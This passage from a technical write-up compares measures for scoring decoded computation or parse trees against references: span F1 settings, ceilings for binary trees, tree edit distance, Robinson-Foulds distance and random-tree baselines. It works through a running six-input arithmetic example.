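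*A Novel Alignment-based Approach for PARSEVAL Measures* (Jo, Park and Park, 2024) avoids such losses by aligning words and sentences before comparing trees. When a parser wrongly splits "Click here To view it." into two sentences, evalb can't score the result, but this method gives it a precision of 5/8 and a recall of 5/7. Computation trees have the same problem when a model splits a long number into several tokens and the reference treats it as one leaf. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021) scored trees from individual attention heads, first averaging the rows and columns of each word's pieces so that both trees had the same leaves. Whichever remedy researchers choose, they should report how many examples they had to drop.

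PARSEVAL remains in use. *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) uses it, without labels, to score learned grammars against annotated transcripts from child language research.

### Settings that change the score

The whole input and each single item are called trivial spans because no decoder can get them wrong. Counting them in the running example would make 9 of 11 spans match and raise F1 from 0.5 to 0.82. Klein and Manning (2002) discard both kinds in the main experiments of *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*. They also tested their parser with evalb on a collection whose reference trees put brackets around many single words. Removing these and other one-child brackets from the reference raised F1 from 51.2 to 63.3 (parsing papers usually multiply F1 by 100), with no change to the parser's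 output.

A node with only one child duplicates that child's span. Suppose the calculation in the running example uses the square root of a + b. The sum and its square root are two results, but both cover a–b. If the researcher counts a–b twice, the reference has five spans, the decoded tree still has four, and F1 falls from 0.5 to 4/9 (0.44). Counting it once keeps F1 at 0.5 but leaves the square root out of the score.

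Punctuation affects the score more than its share of the tokens would suggest. In a calculation, the equivalent is an equals sign at the end. Suppose the reference attaches it at the top, after everything else, which adds a–f to the non-trivial spans. A decoder that does the same with its own tree gets 3 of 5 spans right, for an F1 of 0.6. If it instead groups the equals sign with f, the spans that ended at f now end at the equals sign. Only a–b still matches, and F1 falls to 0.2.

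The averaging method matters more for spans than for links because small trees have few non-trivial spans. A problem with three inputs has one, so its score is either 0 or 1. A problem with two inputs has none, so the researcher has to decide whether to score it as perfect or exclude it. The table combines the running example with a three-input problem that the decoder gets right.

| | Without the whole input | With the whole input |
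|---|---|---|
| Spans pooled over both problems | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| F1 averaged over problems | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, found that papers on unsupervised parsing, in which a program learns to parse without reference trees, differed on so many of these points that they were hard to compare meaningfully. Li, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, then measured the effect of such differences. They ran five parsers on English and Japanese text prepared by fixed rules, and scored every output three ways: pooled over the corpus, averaged over sentences, and with evalb. The first two left out trivial spans and counted duplicates once. Evalb also pools over the corpus, but it includes whole-sentence spans and counts every duplicate.

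The same trees could get F1 scores more than 20 points apart, depending on how F1 was calculated. On Japanese sentences of up to ten words, the output of the neural parser URNNG scored 1.4 when spans were pooled across sentences, 16.6 when F1 was averaged over sentences and 23.4 with evalb. Very short sentences probably explain much of the gap between the pooled and averaged scores, since a sentence with no non-trivial spans raises the average if it counts as perfect but adds nothing to the pooled score.

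The choice can also reverse a ranking. On all English test sentences, without punctuation, an older parser, CCL, beat URNNG 37.4 to 35.9 with pooled scoring but lost 38.0 to 39.6 with evalb. Punctuation had an even larger effect. CCM, the parser from Klein and Manning's paper, scored 0.1 on English sentences when Li and colleagues left the punctuation where the parser had put it. When they moved each final mark to the top of the tree and each mark inside a sentence to the smallest group containing both its neighbours, the score rose to 33.2.

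Span F1 also depends on which examples a researcher keeps. When Li and colleagues trained CCM on short sentences without punctuation, it scored 63.0 on short test sentences and 49.5 on the whole test set. Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, found that the choice can change which model looks best. They trained several versions of the parser PRPN, and the version with the lowest average on sentences of up to ten words produced the best single run on the full test set. The short sentences also had no punctuation, so length is not the only difference. In computation trees, the number of steps corresponds to sentence length, and a score on two-step problems is weak evidence of performance on ten-step ones.

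Li and colleagues recommend reporting means and standard deviations over several runs, on both short and full test sets. They also recommend using evalb, because everyone can run the same code. Klein and Manning had considered evalb less satisfactory for unsupervised parsers. For computation trees, leaving out the span that covers the whole input seems better, since counting it gives every decoder credit for a span it can't miss. But everyone should still be able to run the same code, so researchers who write their own scorer should publish it.

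Tuning on reference trees also affects the score. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) found that using only 15 labelled sentences to choose one parser's settings raised its F1 from 39.0 to 51.5. The same issue arises with trees recovered from transformers. Murty and colleagues' method compares each span's vector with and without its context. They use span F1 to choose the layer up to which a span can still draw on its context, so the method relies on reference trees even though it isn't trained on them.

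### The ceiling for two-way trees

Many decoders, such as top-down splitting at the largest gap, can only split a stretch of input in two. If the reference has a node with three or more children, such a decoder has to add spans that the reference lacks, so it cannot reach an F1 of 1.

Suppose the calculation is (a + b + c + d) − (e + f) and the reference treats the first sum as one step. The reference tree is ((a b c d)(e f)), whose only non-trivial spans are a–d and e–f. A two-way decoder must output four spans. The best it can do is to find both reference spans and add two more inside the first sum, such as a–b and a–c. Recall is then 1, precision is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. In general, if the reference has r non-trivial spans over n items, the ceiling for that tree is

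2r / (r + n − 2)

The running example's decoded tree shares only the span e–f with this reference, so it scores 0.33, half the maximum for a two-way tree.

For parsing, researchers compute the ceiling by splitting the wide nodes of the reference trees in two and scoring the result against the originals. Kim, Dyer and Rush report ceilings of 84.3 for English and 81.1 for Chinese, and Klein and Manning report 87 for short English sentences. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the ceiling averaged over sentences was 83.3 for English but only 62.5 for Japanese. The parser DIORA scored 47.8 on English and 35.1 on Japanese, which are similar shares of those ceilings (57% and 56%).

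A researcher can remove the ceiling by making the reference binary. *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) did this for nested calculations on single digits, such as "[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]", whose answer is 9. Every operator, digit and closing bracket is an item, so this example has nine. If the reference left each list flat, its only non-trivial span would be the inner list, and the formula would give a ceiling of 0.25. Nangia and Bowman instead built up each list from the left, starting with the operator, so that the maximum can be updated one number at a time. A network described in *Ordered Memory* (2019) later reached an F1 of 100% against these trees and got 99.9% of the answers right.

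But the binary reference now includes an order of steps that the calculation may not require. Splitting a + b + c + d from the left gives the tree ((((a b) c) d)(e f)). A model that computes (a + b) + (c + d) and then subtracts e + f has made no mistake, but it gets only three of the four spans and scores 0.75. Similarly, one of Nangia and Bowman's networks grouped three operations oddly and still gave the right answer, because all three were sums that keep only the last digit. When the order within a step is arbitrary, keeping the wide node and reporting the ceiling is fairer than choosing one order. Counting crossing brackets also helps, because a harmless split inside a wide node crosses no brackets.

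### Which computations have spans

Span F1 suits calculations in which every intermediate result covers an unbroken stretch of the input, as in bracketed arithmetic or nested operations on lists. Murty and colleagues trained transformers on list operations, using inputs that combine commands such as "reverse" and "shift" with a list of symbols. The F1 of the trees they recovered rose during training, and their method even found better trees than a probe trained on the reference trees. F1 also rose when they trained transformers on artificial English sentences paired with logical forms, but not when they trained them only to fill in missing words in those sentences. Researchers can therefore use span F1 to track how a tree-like computation develops in a transformer, provided that the task involves such a computation.

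Scores on a single trained network can be misleading, though. Nangia and Bowman trained one of their tree-building networks four times with the same settings, and its F1 against the reference ranged from 18.5 to 71.1. These networks build a tree explicitly and compute along it, so decoding errors can't explain the spread.

As with links, breaking down the score by type helps. In the running example, the decoded tree misses a–d, the only non-trivial reference span that joins two intermediate results. Luo broke down scores by phrase type. The best attention head in BERT reached an F1 of 39.5, about the same as a fixed right-branching tree. But the best head for adverb phrases found 65% of the reference spans, against 38% for the fixed tree. The percentages measure recall, so they don't show how many false spans that head produced.

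Spans fail when the facts that belong together are not adjacent in the prompt. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studies transformers that have to chain pairs of numbers, for example from 59 to 67, from 67 to 74 and from 74 to 42. If the prompt gives the pairs in the order (59, 67), (74, 42), (67, 74), a model that first works out how to get from 59 to 74 combines the first pair with the third. Any span that contains these two also contains the pair between them, so a decoder that outputs spans cannot represent this step. The task of Hou and colleagues has the same problem. In the list 14, 3, 8, 21, 5, the three smallest numbers are 3, 8 and 5, and the shortest span that contains them also contains 21.

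Sorting the facts into proof order before decoding would make the spans unbroken, but it would also give the decoder much of the answer. The model may also process the sorted prompt differently. In the experiments with number pairs, the attention links that mattered for the answer followed the predicted route when the pairs came in a suitable order and became disorganised when they did not. It is better to replace each span with the set of inputs under a node, whether or not they are adjacent. The formula for F1 stays the same, but the decoder must be able to output sets with gaps. Top-down splitting cannot do this, and its highest possible F1 in the example with three pairs would be 0.

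Results that a proof uses more than once cause a different problem, which sets do not solve. In the proof that Fiona is nice, every intermediate statement follows directly or indirectly from "Fiona is green". If the rules are treated as links, as Zhong and colleagues do, "Fiona is green" is the only leaf, and "young", "smart", "red" and "nice" all cover just that leaf. Any arrangement of these four statements has the same trivial span four times, so span F1 has nothing to score. Edge F1 can still distinguish the arrangements because it compares the links.

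## Tree edit distance, and where the three measures disagree

Tree edit distance is the smallest total weight of the single-node edits needed to turn one tree into another. The edits are deletion, insertion and relabelling, and each usually has weight 1. Deleting a node attaches its children to its parent, in the same place and order. Inserting a node does the reverse, so the new node takes over a run of neighbouring children from an existing node. Relabelling a node changes only its label.

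The inputs of a computation tree have names, but a decoder often leaves the inner nodes unnamed. Edit distance then needs artificial labels for them, as *Tree edit distance for leaf-labelled trees on free leafset* points out. The simplest choice is the same blank label for every inner node.

In the running example, the distance is 4. Deleting the nodes for c–d and a–d from the reference tree leaves the root with the children (a b), c, d and (e f). Inserting a node over d and (e f), and then another over c and that new node, produces the decoded tree.

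*Tree-distance and some other variants of evalb* (Emms, 2008) uses an equivalent definition that pairs nodes of one tree with nodes of the other. The pairs must preserve left-to-right order, and if one node is above another in the first tree, its partner must be above the other node's partner in the second. Unpaired nodes count as deletions or insertions, and pairs with different labels count as relabellings. The distance is the smallest total edit weight among all such pairings.

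### Computing the distance

The standard algorithm, which Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published in 1989, compares forests, meaning rows of trees in a fixed order. Let v be the root of the last tree in forest F, and w the root of the last tree in forest G. Then d(F, G) is the smallest of three sums:

- **Delete v:** d(F without v, G) + 1
- **Insert w:** d(F, G without w) + 1
- **Match v with w:** d(what lies below v, what lies below w) + d(the trees before v, the trees before w) + r

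Here r is 0 if v and w have the same label and 1 if they don't. If one forest is empty, the distance is the number of nodes in the other.

The recursion reaches 4 in the running example as follows:

1. It matches the two roots at no cost. This leaves the trees over a–d and e–f on the reference side, and those over a–b and c–f on the decoded side.
2. Matching e–f with c–f would lead to a total of 8, with four insertions below c–f and four deletions to reduce a–d to a–b. It is cheaper to insert c–f and then d–f, at a cost of 2.
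3. The last tree on both sides is now e–f, which matches at no cost. The tree over a–d remains on one side, and a–b, c and d on the other.
4. Deleting a–d and then c–d costs another 2 and removes the last difference.

To avoid repeating work, the algorithm stores each distance in a table. It starts the recursion only at the root and at nodes with a sibling to their left, because the tables for these nodes contain the distances for all the others. Each tree in the example has six such nodes, and the tables have 560 entries in total. Filling them in gives the same minimum, 4.

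For two trees of n nodes, the running time grows at worst with n⁴. *RTED* (2012) gives a finer bound, the product of the two tree sizes and, for each tree, the smaller of its depth and its number of leaves. *An O(n^3)-Time Algorithm for Tree Edit Distance*, by Demaine, Mozes and colleagues, reduced the worst case to n³ and proved that no algorithm of the same family can do better. *Breaking the Cubic Barrier for (Unweighted) Tree Edit Distance* (2021) went below n³ for the case where every operation has weight 1. *Faster Weighted and Unweighted Tree Edit Distance and APSP Equivalence* (Nogler, 2024) lowered the exponent for that case to (3 + ω)/2, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. This is about 2.69 with the value of ω known in 2024.

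If costs can vary from node to node, an algorithm clearly faster than n³ would also give a faster way to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, which many researchers believe is impossible. *Tree Edit Distance* (2026) approximates the distance in nearly linear time. Little of this matters for computation trees with a few dozen nodes. On balanced trees, the algorithm of Demaine and colleagues is slower than Zhang and Shasha's.

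### When the order of children doesn't matter

Since a + b equals b + a, a researcher might want to ignore the order of a node's children, but this makes the edit distance much harder to compute. An inserted node can then become the parent of any subset of a node's children, rather than only consecutive ones, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of children.

In *On the editing distance between unordered labeled trees*, Zhang, Statman and Shasha proved that computing edit distance between unordered trees is NP-complete, even for binary trees with only two labels. NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that stays fast as the input grows. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once, which was already known to be hard. It converts any such collection into two trees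 whose distance falls below a certain threshold exactly when the answer is yes, so a fast algorithm for the distance would also solve the covering problem quickly.

They also describe an algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the number of leaves, k, in one of the trees. One factor in the running time is k! × 2ᵏ, which is a manageable 46,080 for six leaves but more than 10²⁴ for 20. A simpler solution is to keep both trees in the order of the prompt, as the running example does.

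### What to divide by

A distance of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the trees. Researchers therefore usually divide the distance by a measure of tree size and subtract the result from 1, but the measure varies. *FOLBench* (2026), which scores answers after translating them into formal logic, divides by the number of nodes in the larger tree. Emms counts the nodes of both trees but leaves out the words, because nearly all words match. *Evaluating Dependency Parsing* (Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, 2011) leaves out the roots as well.

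Each tree in the running example has 11 nodes, six inputs and five inner nodes. The same distance of 4 gives four different scores.

| Divide by | Number of nodes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes of both trees | 22 | 0.82 |
| All nodes of the larger tree (*FOLBench*) | 11 | 0.64 |
| Inner nodes of both trees (Emms) | 10 | 0.60 |
| Inner nodes without the roots (Tsarfaty and colleagues) | 8 | 0.50 |

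Most of the 0.82 score comes from nodes that the decoder cannot get wrong. Two binary trees over the same six inputs are at most 8 edits apart, because deleting four inner nodes and inserting four others always turns one into the other. With 22 in the denominator, the lowest possible score is 0.64. This minimum approaches 0.5 as the trees get larger.

Dividing by the size of the larger tree can have the opposite problem when the trees' shapes are very different. A root with ten leaves and a chain of 11 nodes are at least 18 operations apart, so their score would be negative. For computation trees, the best divisor is the number of inner nodes below the roots, because only these nodes can differ. Researchers should also report the raw distance so that readers can calculate the other versions.

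### The link to span F1

The last two scores in the table equal the span F1 of the two trees, with and without the span that covers the whole input, because the optimal edits in the running example only delete and insert inner nodes, one for each span that the trees don't share.

Biologists compare evolutionary trees, whose leaves are species, by counting the groups that appear in only one of the two trees. This count is called the Robinson-Foulds distance, and in the running example it is 4 (c–d, a–d, d–f and c–f). *A generalized Robinson-Foulds distance for labeled trees* defines it as an edit distance with two operations, merging an inner node into its parent and splitting a new inner node off an existing one. Neither operation moves the leaves.

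For binary trees over n inputs, McArthur, Zehmakan and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral cluster supertree*, give the exact relation to span F1, without the whole input:

Robinson-Foulds distance = 2(n − 2)(1 − F1)

With six inputs and an F1 of 0.5, the Robinson-Foulds distance is 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4. *phyloPipeR*, a software package for comparing evolutionary trees, divides this distance by the total number of groups in the two trees and subtracts the result from 1, which gives span F1. A paper that reports both the distance and span F1 therefore reports the same information twice. The distance is still easy to compute when the order of children doesn't matter, because it only compares sets.

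Emms shows that when no node has a single child, tree edit distance is never larger than the count of unshared spans. It can be smaller because it also allows deleting an input and putting it back elsewhere, and pairing two inner nodes that cover different inputs.

### One misplaced input

Suppose the reference tree is ((a(b(c(d e)))) f), which combines a through e and adds f last, and the decoded tree is (a(b(c(d(e f))))), which combines e and f first. The trees differ only in where f attaches.

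The reference has the spans a–e, b–e, c–e and d–e, and the decoded tree has b–f, c–f, d–f and e–f. The trees share none of these spans, so span F1 is 0 and the Robinson-Foulds distance is 8, the maximum. The edit distance is only 4, because four operations turn the reference into the decoded tree. The first two delete f and the node over a–e, whose children then move up to the root. The other two insert a node over e and put f back under it.

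Attachment accuracy again depends on the storage rule. If each result is stored at the first item of its span, only f has the wrong parent, so the score is 0.8. If each result is stored at the last item, a, b, c and d attach to e in the reference tree but to f in the decoded tree. Only e has the right parent, so the score is 0.2.

| Measure | Running example | Misplaced f |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment accuracy, results at the first item | 0.8 | 0.8 |
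| Attachment accuracy, results at the last item | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Span F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robinson-Foulds distance | 4 | 8 |
| Tree edit distance | 4 | 4 |
| Edit similarity (divided by 8) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two decoded trees are equally good by edit distance, but by span F1 one is half right and the other entirely wrong. Parsing researchers have long complained that span scoring is too harsh on mistakes of this kind, because attaching one phrase too high changes every span between the correct attachment point and the wrong one. In Emms's example, the span score is 0.25 and the edit-based score is 0.75.

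For a computation tree, though, the harsh score may be right. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and every step is an addition. The reference procedure produces the intermediate results 24, 28, 30 and 31, and the decoded one produces 48, 56, 60 and 62. Both end at 63 but share no intermediate result, so the decoded tree provides no support for the claim that the model computes the intermediate results in the reference tree. Edit distance gives a higher score because all the inner nodes have the same blank label, so it can pair the node for 30 with the node for 62 without an edit.

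A researcher can prevent this by labelling each inner node with the inputs it covers. Pairing two nodes that cover different inputs then adds 1 to the edit distance. With these labels, the distance for the misplaced f rises from 4 to 7, but the running example stays at 4.

Some measures are more lenient than the span count. The Matching Cluster distance, which McArthur and colleagues use alongside Robinson-Foulds, pairs the groups of the two trees and counts how many inputs would have to enter or leave each group. It gives 7 for the running example and 8 for the misplaced f, so the two errors score almost the same. Another measure counts moves of whole subtrees, which *Tree Rearrangement Graphs Admit Paths of Decreasing Robinson-Foulds Distance* describes. By that count, both decoded trees are one move from their references. In the running example, (e f) has moved as a unit to join d.

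The disagreement can go the other way when a step has only one input. Suppose the reference takes the square root of a + b and then halves it, but the decoded tree halves the sum first. The square-root and halving nodes cover a–b in both trees, so span F1 is perfect even if labels must match. But when the sum is 16, the reference gives 2 and the decoded tree gives about 2.83. Edit distance with operator labels is 2, because it depends on which node is above the other.

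### How often the measures disagree in practice

Emms compared six parsers, including two versions of one by Petrov and colleagues, on a standard test set of newspaper sentences. When he scored whole trees, the smaller Petrov version scored slightly higher than Charniak's parser on spans (93.37 to 93.30) but slightly lower on edit distance (94.50 to 94.55). For each parser, the two measures disagreed about which of two parses was better in about 4 to 5% of pairs.

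Rama (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Tree distances for Parser Evaluation*, also found high correlations among Robinson-Foulds, its variants and the usual span scores, and argued that Robinson-Foulds and edit distance capture similar information.

These results come from parsers that are right most of the time, which leaves little room for the measures to differ. Trees decoded from attention or hidden states often score much lower, and a high correlation on good parses does not show that the measures would rank these poorer trees the same way.

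### Comparing trees that follow different conventions

Tsarfaty and colleagues used edit distance to compare parsers trained on different conventions for drawing the same links. They converted all links into nested groups and built a shared reference tree that kept only what the different reference trees agreed on. Then they measured the distance from each parser's output to the shared tree, ignoring any edit also needed to turn that parser's own reference tree into the shared tree.

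The choice of convention seemed to affect attachment accuracy a great deal. One version of a parser scored 91.4% against references in its own convention, while a version trained on an older convention scored only 60.8% against the same references. But when both were compared with the shared reference using the edit-based measure, the older-convention version scored slightly higher, at 0.954 versus 0.950.

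The same method could help when a calculation has several correct trees. Suppose a + b + c + d can be grouped as ((a b)(c d)) or as (((a b) c) d), and e + f is then subtracted. Both reference trees contain the groups a–b, a–d and e–f. A decoded tree that also contains c–d is one deletion away from the shared tree, but that deletion doesn't count because c–d is in the first reference. In the parsing experiments, each parser had its own reference, but a researcher decoding a transformer would have to choose in advance which alternatives to accept.

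Skjærholt (2014), in *A chance-corrected measure of inter-annotator agreement for syntax*, used edit distance to measure how well people agree when they draw trees for the same sentences. His measure is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the mean squared distance between trees for the same sentence and Dₑ is the mean squared distance between all pairs of trees, including those for different sentences. Span F1 cannot supply Dₑ because it only compares trees over the same words.

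Skjærholt tested three versions of the distance on 100 Norwegian sentences, to which he added random errors. The plain distance worked best. Dividing it by the total size of the two trees made the measure too lenient: α was still 14.5% after he had randomised every label and attachment as far as his method allowed. Subtracting the difference in size made it too strict, because many unrelated sentences then had a distance close to 0, and α fell to 15.8% at an error rate of only 10%. Normalisation that makes a single score easier to understand can therefore distort a measure built on many distances.

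Edit distance was also useful when annotators could add or remove nodes. On a Czech-English collection of this kind, plain α was 95.9%, but labelled attachment accuracy was 68.0%, even after leaving out 1,178 of the 3,531 sentences. Attachment accuracy compares nodes by position, so one extra node can misalign all the later ones. A decoder that sometimes misses a statement or adds one would cause the same problem.

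### Scoring reasoning graphs

For graphs in which a result has several uses, researchers use graph edit distance, which counts changes to links as well as to nodes. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, asked language models to answer questions and write out the steps as a graph. They scored each graph as

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (nodes plus links of the larger graph)

and set the score to 0 if the answer was wrong. Exact computation is NP-complete, so they used an approximation.

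The rule about wrong answers strongly affects the averages. On the science questions of ARC, a fine-tuned T5 model answered 93.5% correctly and had a graph similarity of 44.1%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, GPT-3 answered 34.8% correctly and had a similarity of 16.0%. Dividing similarity by accuracy gives the average for correctly answered questions, which is about 47% for T5 and 46% for GPT-3. The apparent difference in graph quality therefore comes almost entirely from answer accuracy. Studies of what a model does internally should report answer accuracy and tree similarity separately.

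Counting nodes in the denominator also gives a decoder credit for nodes it received in advance. The part of the Fiona proof from "green" to "nice" has five statements and six links. A graph with the five statements and no links is six insertions from the reference, so its similarity is 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. In *STREET*, the models had to write the intermediate statements, so they earned part of the credit for nodes. Edge F1, which would be 0 here, is the better choice for a decoder that only has to find links. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) avoids the computationally intensive search because comparing two sets of links is enough when both graphs have the same known nodes.

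A correct explanation can score badly against a single reference. Graphs written by human experts scored lower on two of the *STREET* tasks than on the others, mainly because answers had several valid explanations. *ExplaGraphs* (2021), which scores explanations of everyday arguments, also notes that a graph can take several correct forms.

Adding operations for differences that don't matter can reduce this problem. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) does this for mathematical statements in a formal language, with an extra operation that renames a variable throughout a statement. For arithmetic, the equivalent would be an operation that swaps the two sides of an addition without adding to the distance. Each new operation makes the score more lenient, so researchers should choose the operations before they see the decoded trees.

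### Which measure to report

Span F1 is the best main measure for a claim about intermediate results, because each non-trivial span stands for one result and the score doesn't depend on where the model stores it. Attachment accuracy suits a claim about which positions draw on which others, if the storage rule is part of the claim. Edge F1 suits the same kind of claim when results have several uses.

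Tree edit distance is most useful when the two trees can have different nodes, or when the operators matter as well as the grouping. It is also useful alongside span F1, because a low F1 with a small edit distance, as with the misplaced f, suggests a single error high in the tree rather than many separate ones. This helps diagnose a decoder, but a small edit distance does not make up for a low F1 when the claim is about intermediate results.

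To support a claim that the model follows the whole procedure, we also need exact match, the share of problems in which the decoded tree is entirely right. For binary trees over the same inputs, all three measures give a perfect score to the same trees, so exact match doesn't depend on which one we choose. Partial scores can't replace exact match, because an average span F1 of 0.5 could mean that half the trees are perfect and the other half share nothing with their references, or that every tree is half right. The decoder recovers complete procedures only in the first case. In *STREET*, T5 scored 44.1% on similarity and 17.1% on exact match on ARC.

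Exact match becomes very strict as problems get longer. If a decoder finds each span with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, it gets every span right in a tree with 18 non-trivial spans only 15% of the time. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* found that models often recovered a good part of a data structure even when exact match was zero. It is therefore best to report exact match separately for each number of steps, alongside a partial score. If a problem has several accepted trees, a match with any of them should count.

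## What random trees score, and how many tries chance is given

The decoded tree in the running example has an attachment accuracy of 0.6 and a span F1 of 0.5. To judge these scores, we need to know what a tree would score if it contained no information about the calculation. The average attachment accuracy of a random tree in this example ranges from 0.17 to 0.53, depending on how we draw the tree.

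### Random links

Suppose first that we ignore the direction of links and give every tree over the n items the same probability. A tree has n − 1 links, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items that a link could join. No pair is more likely than another, so the chance that the tree links a given pair is

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

Each reference link therefore has a 2/n chance of appearing in the random tree, so the expected accuracy is also 2/n, which is 0.33 for six items and 0.1 for 20. This holds for any reference tree and any way of drawing random trees that treats all pairs alike.

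With directed links, the score is lower. Suppose the decoder is given f as the root. In a random tree, f is the parent of any other item with probability 2/6, and the remaining 4/6 is split equally among the four other possible parents, giving each 1/6. In the reference tree, f is the parent of d and e, while a, b and c have other parents. The expected accuracy is therefore (2 × 2/6 + 3 × 1/6)/5, or 0.23. If the root is also random, every possible parent has probability 1/6, and the score falls to 0.17.

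In a left-to-right model, only later items can be parents, which makes guessing much easier. Item a has five later items to choose from, b has four, and so on down to e, which can only choose f. If each item picks at random, the expected accuracy is

(1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1)/5 = 0.46

This figure is the same for every six-item reference tree in which each parent is to the right of its children. For ten items it is 0.31.

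### Random spans

For spans, we need to count two-way trees. The Catalan number C(m) is the number of two-way trees over m + 1 items. The values from C(0) to C(5) are 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, so there are 42 two-way trees over the six inputs of the running example.

To count the trees that contain a particular span of k items, build the tree in two parts. There are C(k − 1) ways to arrange the items inside the span. The span then acts as a single item in the rest of the tree, which has n − k + 1 items and C(n − k) arrangements. If all two-way trees are equally likely, the chance of the span is

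C(k − 1) · C(n − k) / C(n − 1)

In the running example, the reference tree has three spans of two items and one of four. The chance that a random tree contains a given span of two is 1 × 14/42, or 0.33, and the chance that it contains the span of four is 5 × 2/42, or 0.24. Both trees have four non-trivial spans, so the expected span F1 is the average of these four chances, 0.31.

The other common way to draw a random two-way tree is to cut the input at a random gap, then cut each part at a random gap, and continue until only single items remain. This is the same as giving every gap a random number and always cutting at the largest. A span of k items appears in the tree if the gaps at its ends are cut before any of the k − 1 gaps inside it. A span that touches one end of the input has only one such outer gap, which must have the largest of k numbers, so the chance is 1/k. A span in the middle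 has two outer gaps, which must have the two largest of k + 1 numbers, so the chance is 2/(k(k + 1)).

The spans a–b and e–f therefore each have a 1/2 chance of appearing in a random tree, a–d has a 1/4 chance and c–d has a 1/3 chance. The expected span F1 is 0.40, compared with 0.31 when all trees are equally likely.

Klein and Manning (2005), in *Natural language grammar induction with a generative constituent-context model*, found a similar difference on English sentences of up to ten words. Trees drawn uniformly scored 30.0, and trees made by random splitting scored 34.8. For six items, splitting gives more weight to balanced trees, although Klein and Manning describe it as giving more weight to unbalanced ones. The uniform draw gives every six-item tree a probability of 1/42. Splitting gives the right-branching tree a probability of 1/120 and the fairly balanced reference tree in the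 running example a probability of 1/15.

Random trees also score lower on longer sentences. In their replication study of the parser PRPN, Htut and colleagues report an F1 of 34.7 for random trees on sentences of up to ten words, and 21.3 on a test set that includes longer ones. The random score should therefore come from problems of the same sizes as those in the test set. It also changes when nodes in the reference tree have more than two children. For the reference ((a b c d)(e f)), random splitting has an expected F1 of 0.25, and the highest F1 a two-way tree can reach is 0.67.

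The storage rule converts two-way trees into links, so they can also be scored that way. For each kind of random tree, the table gives the average score on the running example and how often such a tree scores at least as high as the decoded tree.

| Random tree | Mean attachment accuracy | Reaches 0.6 | Mean span F1 | Reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tree, direction ignored | 0.33 | 17% | – | – |
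| Any tree with root f, directed | 0.23 | 9% | – | – |
| Each item picks a later item | 0.46 | 38% | – | – |
| Any two-way tree | 0.48 | 43% | 0.31 | 36% |
| Random splitting | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 | 48% |

The first three rows have no span scores because many of these trees contain crossing links and so do not correspond to any set of brackets. Only 42 of the 120 trees in which each item picks a later one have no crossing links.

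Depending on the row, either fairly few random trees or more than half of them reach an accuracy of 0.6. A paper that compares its result with "random trees" should therefore state how it drew them.

### Random numbers through the same decoder

The right row for comparison is the one that matches the decoder, and the safest way to find it is to run the same decoder on random numbers instead of the model's. In the running example, the decoder built the tree by splitting top-down at the largest gap. If the five gap distances are independent random numbers, this decoder produces exactly the random-splitting trees in the last row. The decoded tree's scores of 0.6 and 0.5 should therefore be compared with 0.53 and 0.40, and about half of random trees would score at least as well.

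In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) show that the score of random trees depends on the decoder. They filled a table with random numbers for each English sentence and extracted the best tree in two ways. Undirected accuracy was 0.09 with a plain maximum spanning tree and 0.22 when they allowed only trees without crossing links. Ruling out crossings favours short links, and about half of the reference links join neighbouring words. The random non-crossing trees contained 34% of those neighbouring-word links, and the plain ones contained 10%.

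The plain trees' scores are also close to the values given by the formula 2/n. On a set of translated sentences, the trees scored 0.15 in Finnish, where sentences average 12.5 words, and 0.08 in Japanese, where they average 24.7. The formula gives 0.16 and 0.08.

A decoder can also favour one kind of tree so strongly that it cannot produce others. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, examined the older, right-branching variant of top-down splitting. This variant can produce only some of the possible trees, and its bias inflates scores in English. On six items, it can never return ((a b)((c d)(e f))), because after a cut between b and c it must separate c from the rest. With this decoder, an ordinary language model produced trees about as good as those from networks designed to learn hierarchical structure. A uniform random tree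 would not reveal the bias, but trees decoded from random numbers in the same way would, because they share it.

The random numbers should enter the calculation as early as possible. If a decoder measures the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring words, adjacent gaps share a word, so their distances are not independent. The baseline should therefore use random hidden states, which preserve this dependence, rather than random distances. In a left-to-right model, random attention scores should go through the mask and the normalisation before decoding, so that the random trees share the mask's bias towards linking neighbours.

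The random trees must also receive whatever correct information the decoder receives:

- **The root.** On the running example, knowing the root raises the directed score of a uniform random tree from 0.17 to 0.23. In their study of BERT, Htut and colleagues gave the true root to the spanning-tree decoder but not to the right-branching baseline.
- **The nodes.** Suppose a problem contains six useful statements and ten irrelevant ones. If the decoder knows which six are useful, random trees over those six are the right comparison, with an undirected edge F1 of 0.33. If it has to find them, the comparison is with random trees over all 16 statements, whose expected edge F1 is only 0.06.
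- **The thresholds.** If a researcher tunes the decoder's thresholds on reference trees, the random numbers need thresholds tuned in the same way.

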